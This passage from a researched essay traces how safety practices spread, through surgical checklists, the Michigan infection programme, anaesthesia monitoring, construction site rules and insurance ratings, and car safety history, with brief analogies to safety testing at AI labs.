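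Ontario provided a much larger test. In 2010 the provincial government began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist, and nearly all adopted it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with a similar number afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Complications among children who had surgery in the province did not fall either.

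The checklist may still reduce deaths. Urbach's data are compatible with anything from a cut of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight increase, so they rule out a near-halving of deaths in hospitals like Ontario's but not a smaller benefit. Similarly, deaths in the pilot's four rich-country hospitals fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Defenders of the checklist also objected that Urbach and colleagues studied only the three months before and after adoption, which gave staff too little time to get used to speaking up. The objection is reasonable, but it can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, because Haynes and colleagues started collecting data in the first week of use and still found a large effect.

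### Volunteers in South Carolina

In South Carolina, researchers had several years of data and a comparison group. By March 2011, all 65 hospitals that performed surgery in the state had agreed to introduce the checklist. The state hospital association ran a voluntary programme with Gawande's team. The programme had twelve steps, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Each hospital formed a team that included clinicians and executives, and the organisers offered webinars, meetings and on-site coaching. Singer and colleagues report that 64 hospitals took part in at least one activity, but only 23 finished what they regarded as the active phase.

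In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), Haynes and colleagues compared the 14 hospitals that had completed the whole programme by the end of 2013 with 44 others. Among the hospitals that finished, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. Among the rest, they went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a rise small enough to be chance. The relative difference between the two changes was 22% in favour of the hospitals that finished.

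Before the programme began, death rates in the two groups were similar and moving in parallel, so the hospitals that finished were not better to begin with. But they had chosen to volunteer and then to persist. A hospital that appointed an energetic chief of surgery in 2011 might have completed the programme and also improved its nursing, intensive care and other services. Nearly every hospital in the comparison group had also started the programme, so the study compares hospitals that finished with hospitals that did not, rather than hospitals with and without a checklist. Some of the researchers had helped create the programme they were evaluating.

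Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle whether selection explains the result. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018) notes that Michigan's collaborative surgical checklist programme improved neither complications nor deaths, so willing hospitals don't always do better. Scotland introduced the checklist in every acute hospital, so selection is unlikely to explain the results there. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) summarises a study of more than five million Scottish hospital admissions, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. The death rate fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, compared with 0.003 points a year before. Patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement. However, Scotland introduced the checklist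 as part of a wider safety programme, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

Many of the other studies are too small to help much. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 of them, includes an American study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9% and the overall death rate barely changed. Only the fall in infections after bowel surgery was statistically significant, and when researchers look at many outcomes across many specialties, a few are likely to improve by chance.

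The checklist probably saves some lives, but fewer than the pilot suggested. The hospitals and the studies differ too much for any single figure to be very useful.

### What observers saw in the operating room

By 2017 Gawande was warning that checklists would not save lives "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) had already documented this kind of decoupling by comparing a children's hospital's records with what staff did during operations. The records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the incision, but in most of the operations observed, staff covered only 4 of the 13 items.

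Surgical teams outside the children's hospital also often failed to use the checklist fully. *City-Wide Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012) reported that observers in Wichita, Kansas, watched 121 time-outs and saw only one team refer to the checklist on the wall. In South Carolina, Singer and colleagues collected observations of 207 operations at ten hospitals. Teams completed every item on the observers' form in 13% of the operations and at least 80% of the items in 47%. They were more likely to complete the checks than the prompts for conversation. The observers worked at the hospitals they were rating, so the true figures may be lower. *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist performance* (Singer, Molina and Li, 2016) found that teams carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of operations.

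Even a team that reads out every item may not be listening. In an experiment covering 1,800 operations on children, surgeons deliberately gave a wrong detail, such as the wrong name or the wrong side of the body, during 120 of the time-outs. Somebody spoke up in only 54% of these cases, usually an anaesthetist and hardly ever a trainee doctor or a medical student.

Teams tend to use the checklist properly when they have been told why they should. Conley, Singer and colleagues interviewed surgeons and the people in charge of the checklist at five hospitals in Washington State for *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011). Where those leaders explained the reasons for the checklist and showed staff how to use it, staff accepted it and used it thoroughly. Where they didn't, staff became frustrated, lost interest and eventually abandoned it, even though it was compulsory.

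Five hospitals is a small sample, and interviews can make success look more deliberate than it was, but the larger South Carolina data are consistent with the findings. Hospitals whose project leaders reported good results differed most from the rest in how involved their senior managers were, which was also the part of the programme where hospitals scored lowest on average. Berry, Edmondson and Gibbons (2018) likewise found in *Scaling safety* that hospitals which invested more time and money used the checklist more. Causation could partly run the other way, since a team that already works well together will find a briefing easy, and a manager may prefer to be seen with a project that is succeeding.

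A before-and-after case at a single hospital avoids part of this problem. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014) studied a Texas children's hospital, probably the same one, since the team included Levy. ECRI (2014) reported that adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. Staff helped adapt the checklist to their own work, and the hospital spelled out what each item meant and how to run the pauses. Previously, everyone had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but nobody had told them, so much of what looked like resistance may have been confusion.

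Teams still skip the checklist when they are in a hurry. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a recent audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. They held a time-out in 67% of emergencies and marked the site in only 20%. In South Carolina, however, Singer and colleagues found that teams completed the factual checks more often in urgent or disrupted operations than in calm ones. Pressure doesn't always make people skip a safety practice, and some become more careful when they can see that a case is risky.

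### The Michigan programme and its English repeat

Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, made the case for checklists a few years before Gawande did. His list concerned central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein and which can let bacteria into the blood. The five steps were washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, preferring a vein under the collarbone, and removing any line the patient no longer needed. Pronovost and colleagues introduced the list in more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan and reported the results in 2006. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use.

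This study also lacked a control group, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the existing trend. The programme therefore probably worked. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) asked why, and rejected the popular explanation that a simple checklist was responsible, since doctors already knew that they should wash their hands.

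Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue that the programme changed what people in the units expected of one another. Staff from across the state met regularly and spoke by telephone, so each unit knew what the others were doing and didn't want to lag behind. The organisers presented infections, which many had regarded as unavoidable in intensive care, as a problem that doctors and nurses could solve themselves. Pronovost's team asked infection-control specialists from outside the units to report each unit's infection rate, which made a poor record hard to ignore. The organisers mostly relied on persuasion, but occasionally threatened sanctions against units that fell behind. Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed this explanation after the programme, partly from the recollections of its own team, including Pronovost, so it is a well-informed hypothesis that their study didn't test.

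A programme in England soon came closer to a test, because hospitals joined it at different times and those taking part could be compared with those still waiting. A government agency ran the programme, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 intensive-care units between 2009 and 2011, and the units joined in four groups. It ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 patient-days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. But units still waiting to join had been improving just as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling at the same rate.

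For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their work, staff in five used it to strengthen what they were already doing, and it changed little in the other eleven. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a central line, rather than fill it in afterwards, and staff in only two consistently did so.

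The English organisers had copied the content of the Michigan programme but little of its contact between units. Michigan began with six weeks of weekly calls and then held statewide workshops every six months. In England, staff from different units did not meet again after their group's two training events, and the organisers gave up on conference calls because so few people joined. Most staff therefore believed that whatever their own unit did was normal. This matters under Bicchieri's definition of a norm, because people can't conform to what their peers do if they don't know what it is.

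Many doctors also saw the programme as one more order from above, and some suspected the government would use their infection figures against them. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". In another, hospital executives emailed staff to ask why they had not submitted their data. A senior nurse there said people had gone back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how they inserted lines.

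Staff in the transformed unit had assumed they had no particular problem, and were shocked when their own figures showed a high infection rate. A young senior doctor then brought doctors and nurses together to fix it. When doctors inserted a line, an experienced nurse watched and was allowed to interrupt. The senior doctors let the nurses observe them too, so that juniors could see that the rules applied to everyone. The infection rate fell to zero. In a different unit, a junior doctor described putting in lines with only gloves because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

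In England, government pressure may well have reduced infections before Matching Michigan began, so the evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that engagement works and mandates don't. The government had been pressing hospitals on infection for years, with compulsory reporting, inspections and official lists of the same basic steps. Staff found this campaign harsh, but the first group of units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 patient-days, less than half of Michigan's starting rate. When Matching Michigan arrived, staff in most of the units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited already followed the main hygiene steps, including in the two units outside the programme.

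### How anaesthetic monitoring became standard

Anaesthetists had already shown how quickly a profession can adopt a safety standard. In the early 1980s they were a small share of the doctors covered by Harvard's malpractice insurer but accounted for a much larger share of its payouts. A committee of anaesthetists from Harvard's teaching hospitals reviewed the accidents and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them. In 1985 the hospitals adopted a common minimum standard that required an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing tube came loose.

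The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a similar standard for the whole country in October 1986. Insurers elsewhere began to offer lower premiums to anaesthetists who monitored their patients properly, and within a few years such monitoring was routine. Anaesthetists who ignored the standard risked paying more for insurance and, after an accident, having to explain to a court why they hadn't done what their profession expected.

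The evidence that the standard itself saved lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. Serious anaesthetic accidents among healthy patients were so rare, even before 1985, that Harvard's hospitals could not show a statistically reliable fall. Anaesthetists were also buying pulse oximeters at the time, before the national society required them in 1990. The standard is still one of the best examples of a practice becoming widespread.

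An insurer's backing does not guarantee the same result. Colorado's main malpractice insurer joined the state's hospital association and medical society in 2010 to standardise the surgical checklist. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports 854 observations at ten hospitals. Physicians took an active part in the checklist in only 71% of them, and in 9% the observer noted that most of the team wasn't paying attention.

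Part of the difference lies in the practices themselves. An alarm on a breathing tube sounds whether or not the anaesthetist believes in it, and an inspector can easily see whether the machine is there. A briefing works only if people listen and feel able to object, and a completed form doesn't show whether they did. An organisation can therefore spread equipment and simple procedures largely by requiring them. If a practice depends on people speaking candidly, leaders also have to explain the reason for it, follow it themselves where junior staff can see, and accept correction from them. They should also send someone to watch the work from time to time rather than rely on completed forms.

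## How did basic protection become a condition of work on building sites?

A hard hat is easier to require than a surgical briefing because a foreman can see from across the site who is wearing one. Even so, the United States did not require hard hats nationally until nearly forty years after a chief engineer in San Francisco did. Fall protection takes more money and time than a hat, and many small jobs still lack it.

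### The Golden Gate Bridge

When work on the Golden Gate Bridge began in January 1933, builders expected about one death for every million dollars spent on high steel, according to PBS's *Men Who Built the Bridge*. By that rule, about 35 men would die building a $35 million bridge. Joseph Strauss, the chief engineer, wanted his project to be an exception. Russell Cone, who supervised safety on the site, made sure the men always wore hard hats. The hats came from the E.D. Bullard Company, which had made them for miners.

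*Making an icon*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, quotes a bridge worker who recalled that anyone caught on the catwalks without a hat or a safety belt would lose his job. This was a serious threat because a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. A cable supervisor remembered that somebody was always waiting at the base of the tower for a man to fall and leave a vacancy.

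In 1936 Strauss added a net under the whole roadway, ten feet wider than the bridge. It cost about $130,000, or roughly 0.4% of the project's budget. Many people considered this exorbitant, and Strauss had to fight for the board's permission, as KQED's *Life on the Gate* recounts. The net caught 19 men. Workers said they moved faster above it, so it may have paid back some of its cost.

Only one man had died on the bridge by the middle of February 1937. On 17 February, a five-ton work platform broke loose and tore through the net. Ten men died, as Press Association's *Bridge Tragedy* reported from San Francisco that day. The total of 11 deaths was still less than a third of what the rule of thumb predicted. That rule is too crude to show how many lives the precautions saved, but the drop to the water was about 220 feet, so most of the 19 men the net caught would probably have died without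 it.

Other builders were free to ignore this example. Strauss had a famous project and a board he could persuade, but most contractors won work by bidding less than their competitors. A contractor who included a net in the price risked losing the job to one who didn't. Two AI labs deciding whether to spend weeks on testing face much the same dilemma.

### The law of 1970

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave most private employers in the United States a legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It also created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes detailed rules and inspects workplaces. On building sites, OSHA requires hard hats wherever a falling or flying object could injure a worker's head. Since 1995 it has also required guardrails, nets or harnesses for most construction work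 six feet or more above a lower level.

In principle, such rules solve the bidding problem because every contractor has to pay for the same protection, but a contractor can still save money by breaking them if inspectors rarely come. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 and were responsible for about 8 million workplaces. At that rate, visiting each workplace once would take more than a century. Inspectors concentrate on construction and manufacturing, but the average inspection between 2009 and 2013 led to only about $4,600 in penalties.

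### How clients made safety a condition of bidding

Large clients had more power over contractors because they could refuse to hire them. They could also judge a contractor's safety record by an existing measure, the experience modification rate. American employers generally have to insure their workers against injury, and rating bureaus set up by the insurance industry calculate this rate for each employer above a certain size. NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), from the largest of these bureaus, describes the rate in its simplest form as an employer's actual losses divided by its expected losses. An employer with a rate of 1 has had the losses expected for a business of its size and type. The insurer multiplies the employer's basic premium by the rate, so a contractor with more injuries pays a higher premium.

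The full formula includes two adjustments. It divides each claim at a fixed amount into a primary part, which counts in full, and an excess part, which counts only partly. It also adds a constant, called ballast, to both halves of the fraction, which pulls the result towards 1. Without such adjustments, a single accident could make a small firm's premium soar, as WCIRB, California's rating bureau, explains. The formula published by the North Carolina Rate Bureau simplifies to:

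rate = (Ap + H + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee) / (Ep + H + Ee)

Ap and Ae are the actual primary and excess losses, and Ep and Ee are the expected ones. H is the ballast, and W is the weight given to actual excess losses.

Suppose two contractors of the same size each have expected losses of $100,000 over three years, $40,000 primary and $60,000 excess. The ballast is $30,000, W is 0.2, and the first $20,000 of each claim is primary. Both firms have a basic premium of $200,000 a year.

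Contractor A had one fall that cost $120,000 and three lesser injuries that kept people off work and cost $10,000 each. Its primary losses are $50,000 and its excess losses are $100,000. The top of the fraction is 50,000 + 30,000 + 20,000 + 48,000 = 148,000 and the bottom is 130,000, which gives a rate of 1.14, so Contractor A pays $228,000 a year. Contractor B had a single $10,000 injury. Its rate is 88,000 / 130,000, or 0.68, so it pays $136,000 a year.

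Contractor A now has to recover an extra $92,000 a year through its prices. It may also lose the chance to compete. If a refinery owner accepts only bidders with a rate of 1 or lower, B wins the job at $5.1 million even if A would have done it for $5 million.

The number of injuries matters more in this formula than their total cost. If A's $150,000 of losses had come from ten injuries costing $15,000 each, its rate would have been 1.75.

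Researchers used the rate to measure safety before clients widely used it to choose contractors. *Reducing Construction Accidents* (1976) compared the rates of 23 construction firms and concluded that top managers could significantly reduce accident costs by their own actions. In 1982 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, urged clients to consider safety records when choosing contractors. Its members bought factories, refineries and power stations, and paid for accidents through their contractors' prices.

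This is an example of DiMaggio and Powell's coercive process. Even managers who don't believe in a safety rule have a reason to follow it if ignoring it would lose the contractor its best customers. A client can also write its own rules into the contract and turn away anyone who arrives without a hard hat or a harness.

Pressure from clients seems to have helped. The Construction Industry Institute's *The Owner's Role in Construction Safety* reports that projects had better safety records when their owners set safety objectives, selected safe contractors and took part in managing safety. Huang and Hinze's *Owner's Role in Construction Safety* bases its analysis on interviews about large projects. Comparing projects this way can't show how much of the difference the owners' involvement caused, because owners who care about safety may also allow more time and money for the work.

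### Random inspections and public naming

Studies of enforcement give firmer evidence that outside pressure reduces injuries, although the two best known cover many industries besides construction. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Levine (2012) told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years.

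The researchers used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to keep them properly, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even as actual injuries fall. The researchers also found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, though they could not rule out small losses.

The study is slightly weaker than a true randomised trial because the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw and had to choose the comparison group themselves. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

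Publicity can reach firms that inspectors never visit. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so firms had little chance to aim just below it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near workplaces penalized slightly above the cutoff with what happened near otherwise similar workplaces penalized slightly below it.

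After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also became less common nearby. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke University, where Johnson worked.

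The figure of 210 inspections is less certain than the finding that publicity works. It depends on how many nearby firms a release influences and on how much an ordinary inspection achieves. In his 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that a release was equivalent to "at least 40" inspections, which he called conservative.

The effect also depended on union strength. Firms improved substantially where unions were strong, even if their own workers had no union, and did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Car buyers can respond to public safety ratings by choosing another model, but a labourer with no other job offer has much less power over an employer.

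### The cost of rewarding low injury numbers

A contractor can lower its injury figures by preventing injuries or by failing to record them. In the worked example, suppose Contractor A persuades the three workers with lesser injuries not to claim, and pays their $30,000 in costs itself. Its rate falls from 1.14 to 0.91, which saves it $46,000 a year in premiums and lets it bid for the refinery, although its site is as dangerous as before.

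Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) looked for injuries missing from the official logs of contractors building a large semiconductor factory. The factory's owner had arranged the injury insurance for the site, so they could compare each contractor's log with the injuries reported to that insurer. The study covered 37 companies and 2,400 workers, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013). *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a study of a Korean semiconductor company, cites their finding that companies with a poor safety climate, where workers thought management gave safety a low priority, left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

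Under-reporting on this scale could reverse a client's ranking of contractors. If two companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor safety climate would record 19 and the one with the good safety climate would record 53. A client who compared only the logs would think the company with the poor climate was nearly three times as safe and would hire it.

Insurance claims were the more complete record in this case, which favours using the experience modification rate instead of the log. But workers can also keep injuries from the insurer. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed 1,020 apprentices in and around Chicago and St Louis for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Of those who had ever been injured at work, only 23% had filed a claim. About 15% of all the apprentices knew of colleagues who had used their private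 health insurance for a work injury, most often because employers disapproved of people who filed claims.

The survey doesn't show that prizes for injury-free work suppress reporting, as many suspect they do. Apprentices said that injuries usually got reported about half as often on sites that disciplined injured workers as on other sites. Reporting was slightly more common on sites that rewarded individuals or crews for avoiding injuries, perhaps because better-run companies are more likely to offer prizes. In the survey by Moore and colleagues, 36 construction workers admitted to having hidden an injury. As reasons, 26 said the injury was too small to matter, nine said they feared that a contractor wouldn't hire them again, and five cited a safety bonus. Fear of losing work therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the bonus, and clients who bar contractors for high injury numbers give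 them a reason to create that fear.

Clients can also reward precautions rather than low injury counts. In a randomised trial on eight building sites, Sparer and colleagues (2016) tested a programme that recognised crews for safe conditions, such as those an inspector can see on a walk around the site. The programme raised workers' ratings of the safety climate by about 1.6 points on a 50-point scale compared with the other sites, according to eLCOSH's *Safety Culture and Safety Climate*, a bibliography of research on the subject. That gain is small, and the trial doesn't establish that injuries fell, but crews couldn't earn the recognition by hiding injuries.

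### Small contractors and falls

Deaths are a better basis for comparison because employers can rarely hide them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,075 deaths in construction in 2023, or 9.6 for every 100,000 full-time workers. The rate in Great Britain has recently been around 2 per 100,000. Britain leaves most road deaths out of its figures, but too few American building workers die on the road to account for the gap. British law has given clients and designers their own safety duties since the 1990s, which may partly explain the lower rate.

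Falls are the leading cause of death on building sites in both countries, accounting for nearly two-fifths of the deaths in America and about half in Britain. People who build and repair houses are particularly at risk. In a survey of 252 roofers in the American Midwest, which eLCOSH also lists, those who worked on houses were 2.28 times as likely to have fallen as those who worked on commercial buildings. Falls were also associated with whether the company had a fall protection programme and enforced the use of equipment.

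Most of the pressures that changed large sites hardly reach a small roofing firm. Its customers are homeowners, who seldom ask about injury rates. It may pay too little in premiums to have an experience modification rate. It moves on after a few days, so an inspector is unlikely to find it. Unlike nuclear plant operators, it has no industry peers who inspect its work. Its injuries often go uncounted too. EHS Today's *National Injury Stats May Underestimate Construction Injuries* reports researchers' estimate that 42,000 injuries serious enough to keep someone off work go unreported at small American construction firms each year. The researchers urged OSHA to give these firms more attention and help.

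Fall protection also adds proportionally more to a small crew's job than to a large crew's. On a tower that takes two years to build, guardrails and anchor points protect hundreds of people and add little to the price. Two people replacing a few tiles have to attach an anchor to the roof, put on harnesses and move their lines as they work, which can take longer than the repair itself.

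## How did carmakers come to compete on safety?

A homeowner gains little by choosing a roofer with a good injury record, but people who buy a safer car protect themselves and their families, which gives carmakers a reason to compete on safety. In the middle of the twentieth century, however, most American car executives believed that safety didn't sell, and some thought that even mentioning crashes would put customers off. Carmakers competed on styling and horsepower instead.

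They had some evidence for this. In 1949 the American carmaker Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that people had used only 1,000 of the belts. According to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, many drivers expected to be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, and others feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. But when Cornell University researchers collected accident reports from police and doctors in the early 1950s, they found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Fire and water each played a part in well under 1% of accidents that injured someone.

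### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford's engineers took the Cornell research seriously and did their own. They compared 81 cars that had belts with 81 that didn't, matched by model, type of accident and speed of impact, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would give way slowly under a driver's chest. Buyers could add belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television.

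Within months Ford was losing its sales battle with Chevrolet, a General Motors (GM) brand. In January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered the publicity department to go back to promoting styling and performance. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's description of one of the advertisements.

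The sales figures don't support that conclusion. Ford sold 25.5% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but the whole industry sold 26.6% fewer, and Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars that year, while Ford had barely changed its own.

Demand for the belts surprised Ford. The company announced that one buyer in seven had ordered them, although Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%. Most buyers didn't order them, but only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year and 6% tinted glass. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly had to make 1,000 a day and couldn't keep up. Most of these numbers come from Ford, and none shows that the campaign raised sales. It probably did no harm, though, and it showed that a sizeable minority of customers would pay for protection.

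GM disliked the campaign. One of its engineers had chaired an industry committee that declared it "unethical" for engineers to recommend belts until someone proved they did more good than harm. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the committee's report, so the industry never released it. Ronan, relying largely on the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, adds that GM executives pressed Ford to drop the campaign because talk of collisions hurt everyone's sales. GM had said it would not offer belts, and appeals from doctors had not changed its policy, but Ford's advertising did within a few months. GM was offering belts by late autumn 1955.

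Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next ten years is surely far too high. It is ten times Ford's figure of 20,000 lives that belts in every vehicle could save each year, so it assumes that every car on the road would have had belts immediately and that nearly everyone would have worn them.

### Volvo's three-point belt

The belts Ford sold crossed only the lap. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo in Sweden, spent about a year designing a belt that also held the chest and that a driver could fasten with one hand, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Its two straps met beside the hip and formed a V pointing towards the floor. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, this shape kept the belt in position during a crash, unlike an earlier Y-shaped design.

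Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in Sweden in 1959 and had front belts in all its cars by 1963. It let every other carmaker use its patented design for free. Volvo gave up licence fees and exclusive use of the design, but it gained a reputation for safety that it still advertises. In 1967 Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, presented a study of 28,000 Swedish accidents in which nobody wearing it had died at a speed below about 60 miles an hour.

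Rivals were slow to adopt the belt, even though the design was free and the evidence for it was good. Most American cars had only lap belts until federal law required shoulder belts in 1968.

### Nader, General Motors and the law of 1966

Ralph Nader, a little-known lawyer in his early thirties, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The industry usually blamed accidents on drivers and roads. Nader argued that carmakers knew how to make crashes survivable but chose to spend the money on styling. His first chapter attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he said could make drivers lose control.

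A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings on car safety, and Nader had been advising it. At a hearing in July 1965, GM's leaders had admitted under questioning from Senator Robert Kennedy that the company made $1.7 billion in profit in 1964 and spent about $1.25 million on safety research.

GM then hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. They followed him and questioned his acquaintances about his politics and his sex life. Reporters found out, and on 22 March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in front of the subcommittee and the television cameras. The book became a bestseller. That summer both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it, and President Johnson signed it in September.

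The act let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms (Federal Register, 2017). Carmakers certify that their own cars comply and do not need government approval before selling them, but the government can test the cars afterwards and order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has done this work since 1970.

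It is hard to say how much of this was Nader's doing. Road deaths were rising, doctors had been debating federal regulation since 1955, and the hearings had begun before his book came out, so Congress might well have passed some law anyway. But GM's hiring of detectives to investigate Nader made it very awkward for anyone to take the company's side. The early Corvair was his most famous example but also his weakest, since government tests published in 1972 found that it handled no worse than similar cars of its day. His wider argument, that designers can make crashes less deadly, has held up well.

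### Getting people to wear belts

From 1968 the law required belts in new American cars but did not require anyone to wear them. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) describes the seat belt campaign that the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public-service advertisements, ran from 1961 to 1973. Some people at the council had worried that the campaign would be as unpopular as the belts. NHTSA then tried engineering, and most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress barred the agency from requiring it before the end of 1974. In the early 1980s only about 14% of people in the front seats wore belts.

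In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. That July Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, ruled that carmakers must install airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by 1989. To avoid the requirement, carmakers paid for a lobbying campaign that helped persuade many other states to pass belt laws. Too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so carmakers had to install the equipment anyway.

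Seat belt use in the United States reached about 42% in 1987, 71% in 2000 and 91% in 2024. Two decades of advertising had achieved little, so the speed of the first rise is good evidence that the laws caused much of it. But roughly three-quarters of people in New Hampshire wear belts even though the state has no belt law for adults. For many Americans, wearing a belt has become a habit in Bicchieri's sense, like brushing their teeth.

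### How a crash becomes a star rating

A carmaker gets no credit for exceeding a legal safety standard, because buyers can see only that its cars passed. In the late 1970s NHTSA began crashing cars at 35 miles an hour, five more than the legal test required, and publishing the results. It converted the results into star ratings for 1994 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, started its own series of crash tests in 1995.

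In NHTSA's frontal test, technicians put a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman beside it, and run the car into a solid wall. Sensors in each dummy record what happens to the head, neck, chest and thighs. NHTSA converts each measurement into a probability of serious injury and combines the four:

P = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh)

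It then divides P by 15%, which was close to the average risk in new cars when it set the scale. A result below 0.67 earns five stars, 0.67 to 1 earns four, 1 to 1.33 earns three, 1.33 to 2.67 earns two, and anything higher earns one.

Suppose the driver dummy's risks are 2% for the head, 5% for the neck, 3% for the chest and 1% for the thighs. P is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99), or 10.6%. Dividing by 15% gives 0.71, so the driver's seat gets four stars. If engineers reduce the neck risk from 5% to 3%, P falls to 8.7% and the ratio falls to 0.58, so the seat gets five stars. NHTSA combines the results for both seats with those from its side-impact and rollover tests into the overall rating on the window sticker.

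Such a scale gives engineers a precise target and salespeople something to advertise. The Future of Life Institute borrows the idea to grade AI companies, though it relies mainly on documents rather than crash tests.

### Euro NCAP's first results

Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety ratings programme. It published its first results in February 1997, for seven small cars. In its frontal test, 40% of the car's front hit a crushable barrier at 64 kilometres an hour. The Ford Fiesta and the Volkswagen Polo did best, with three stars out of four, and the Rover 100 got one.

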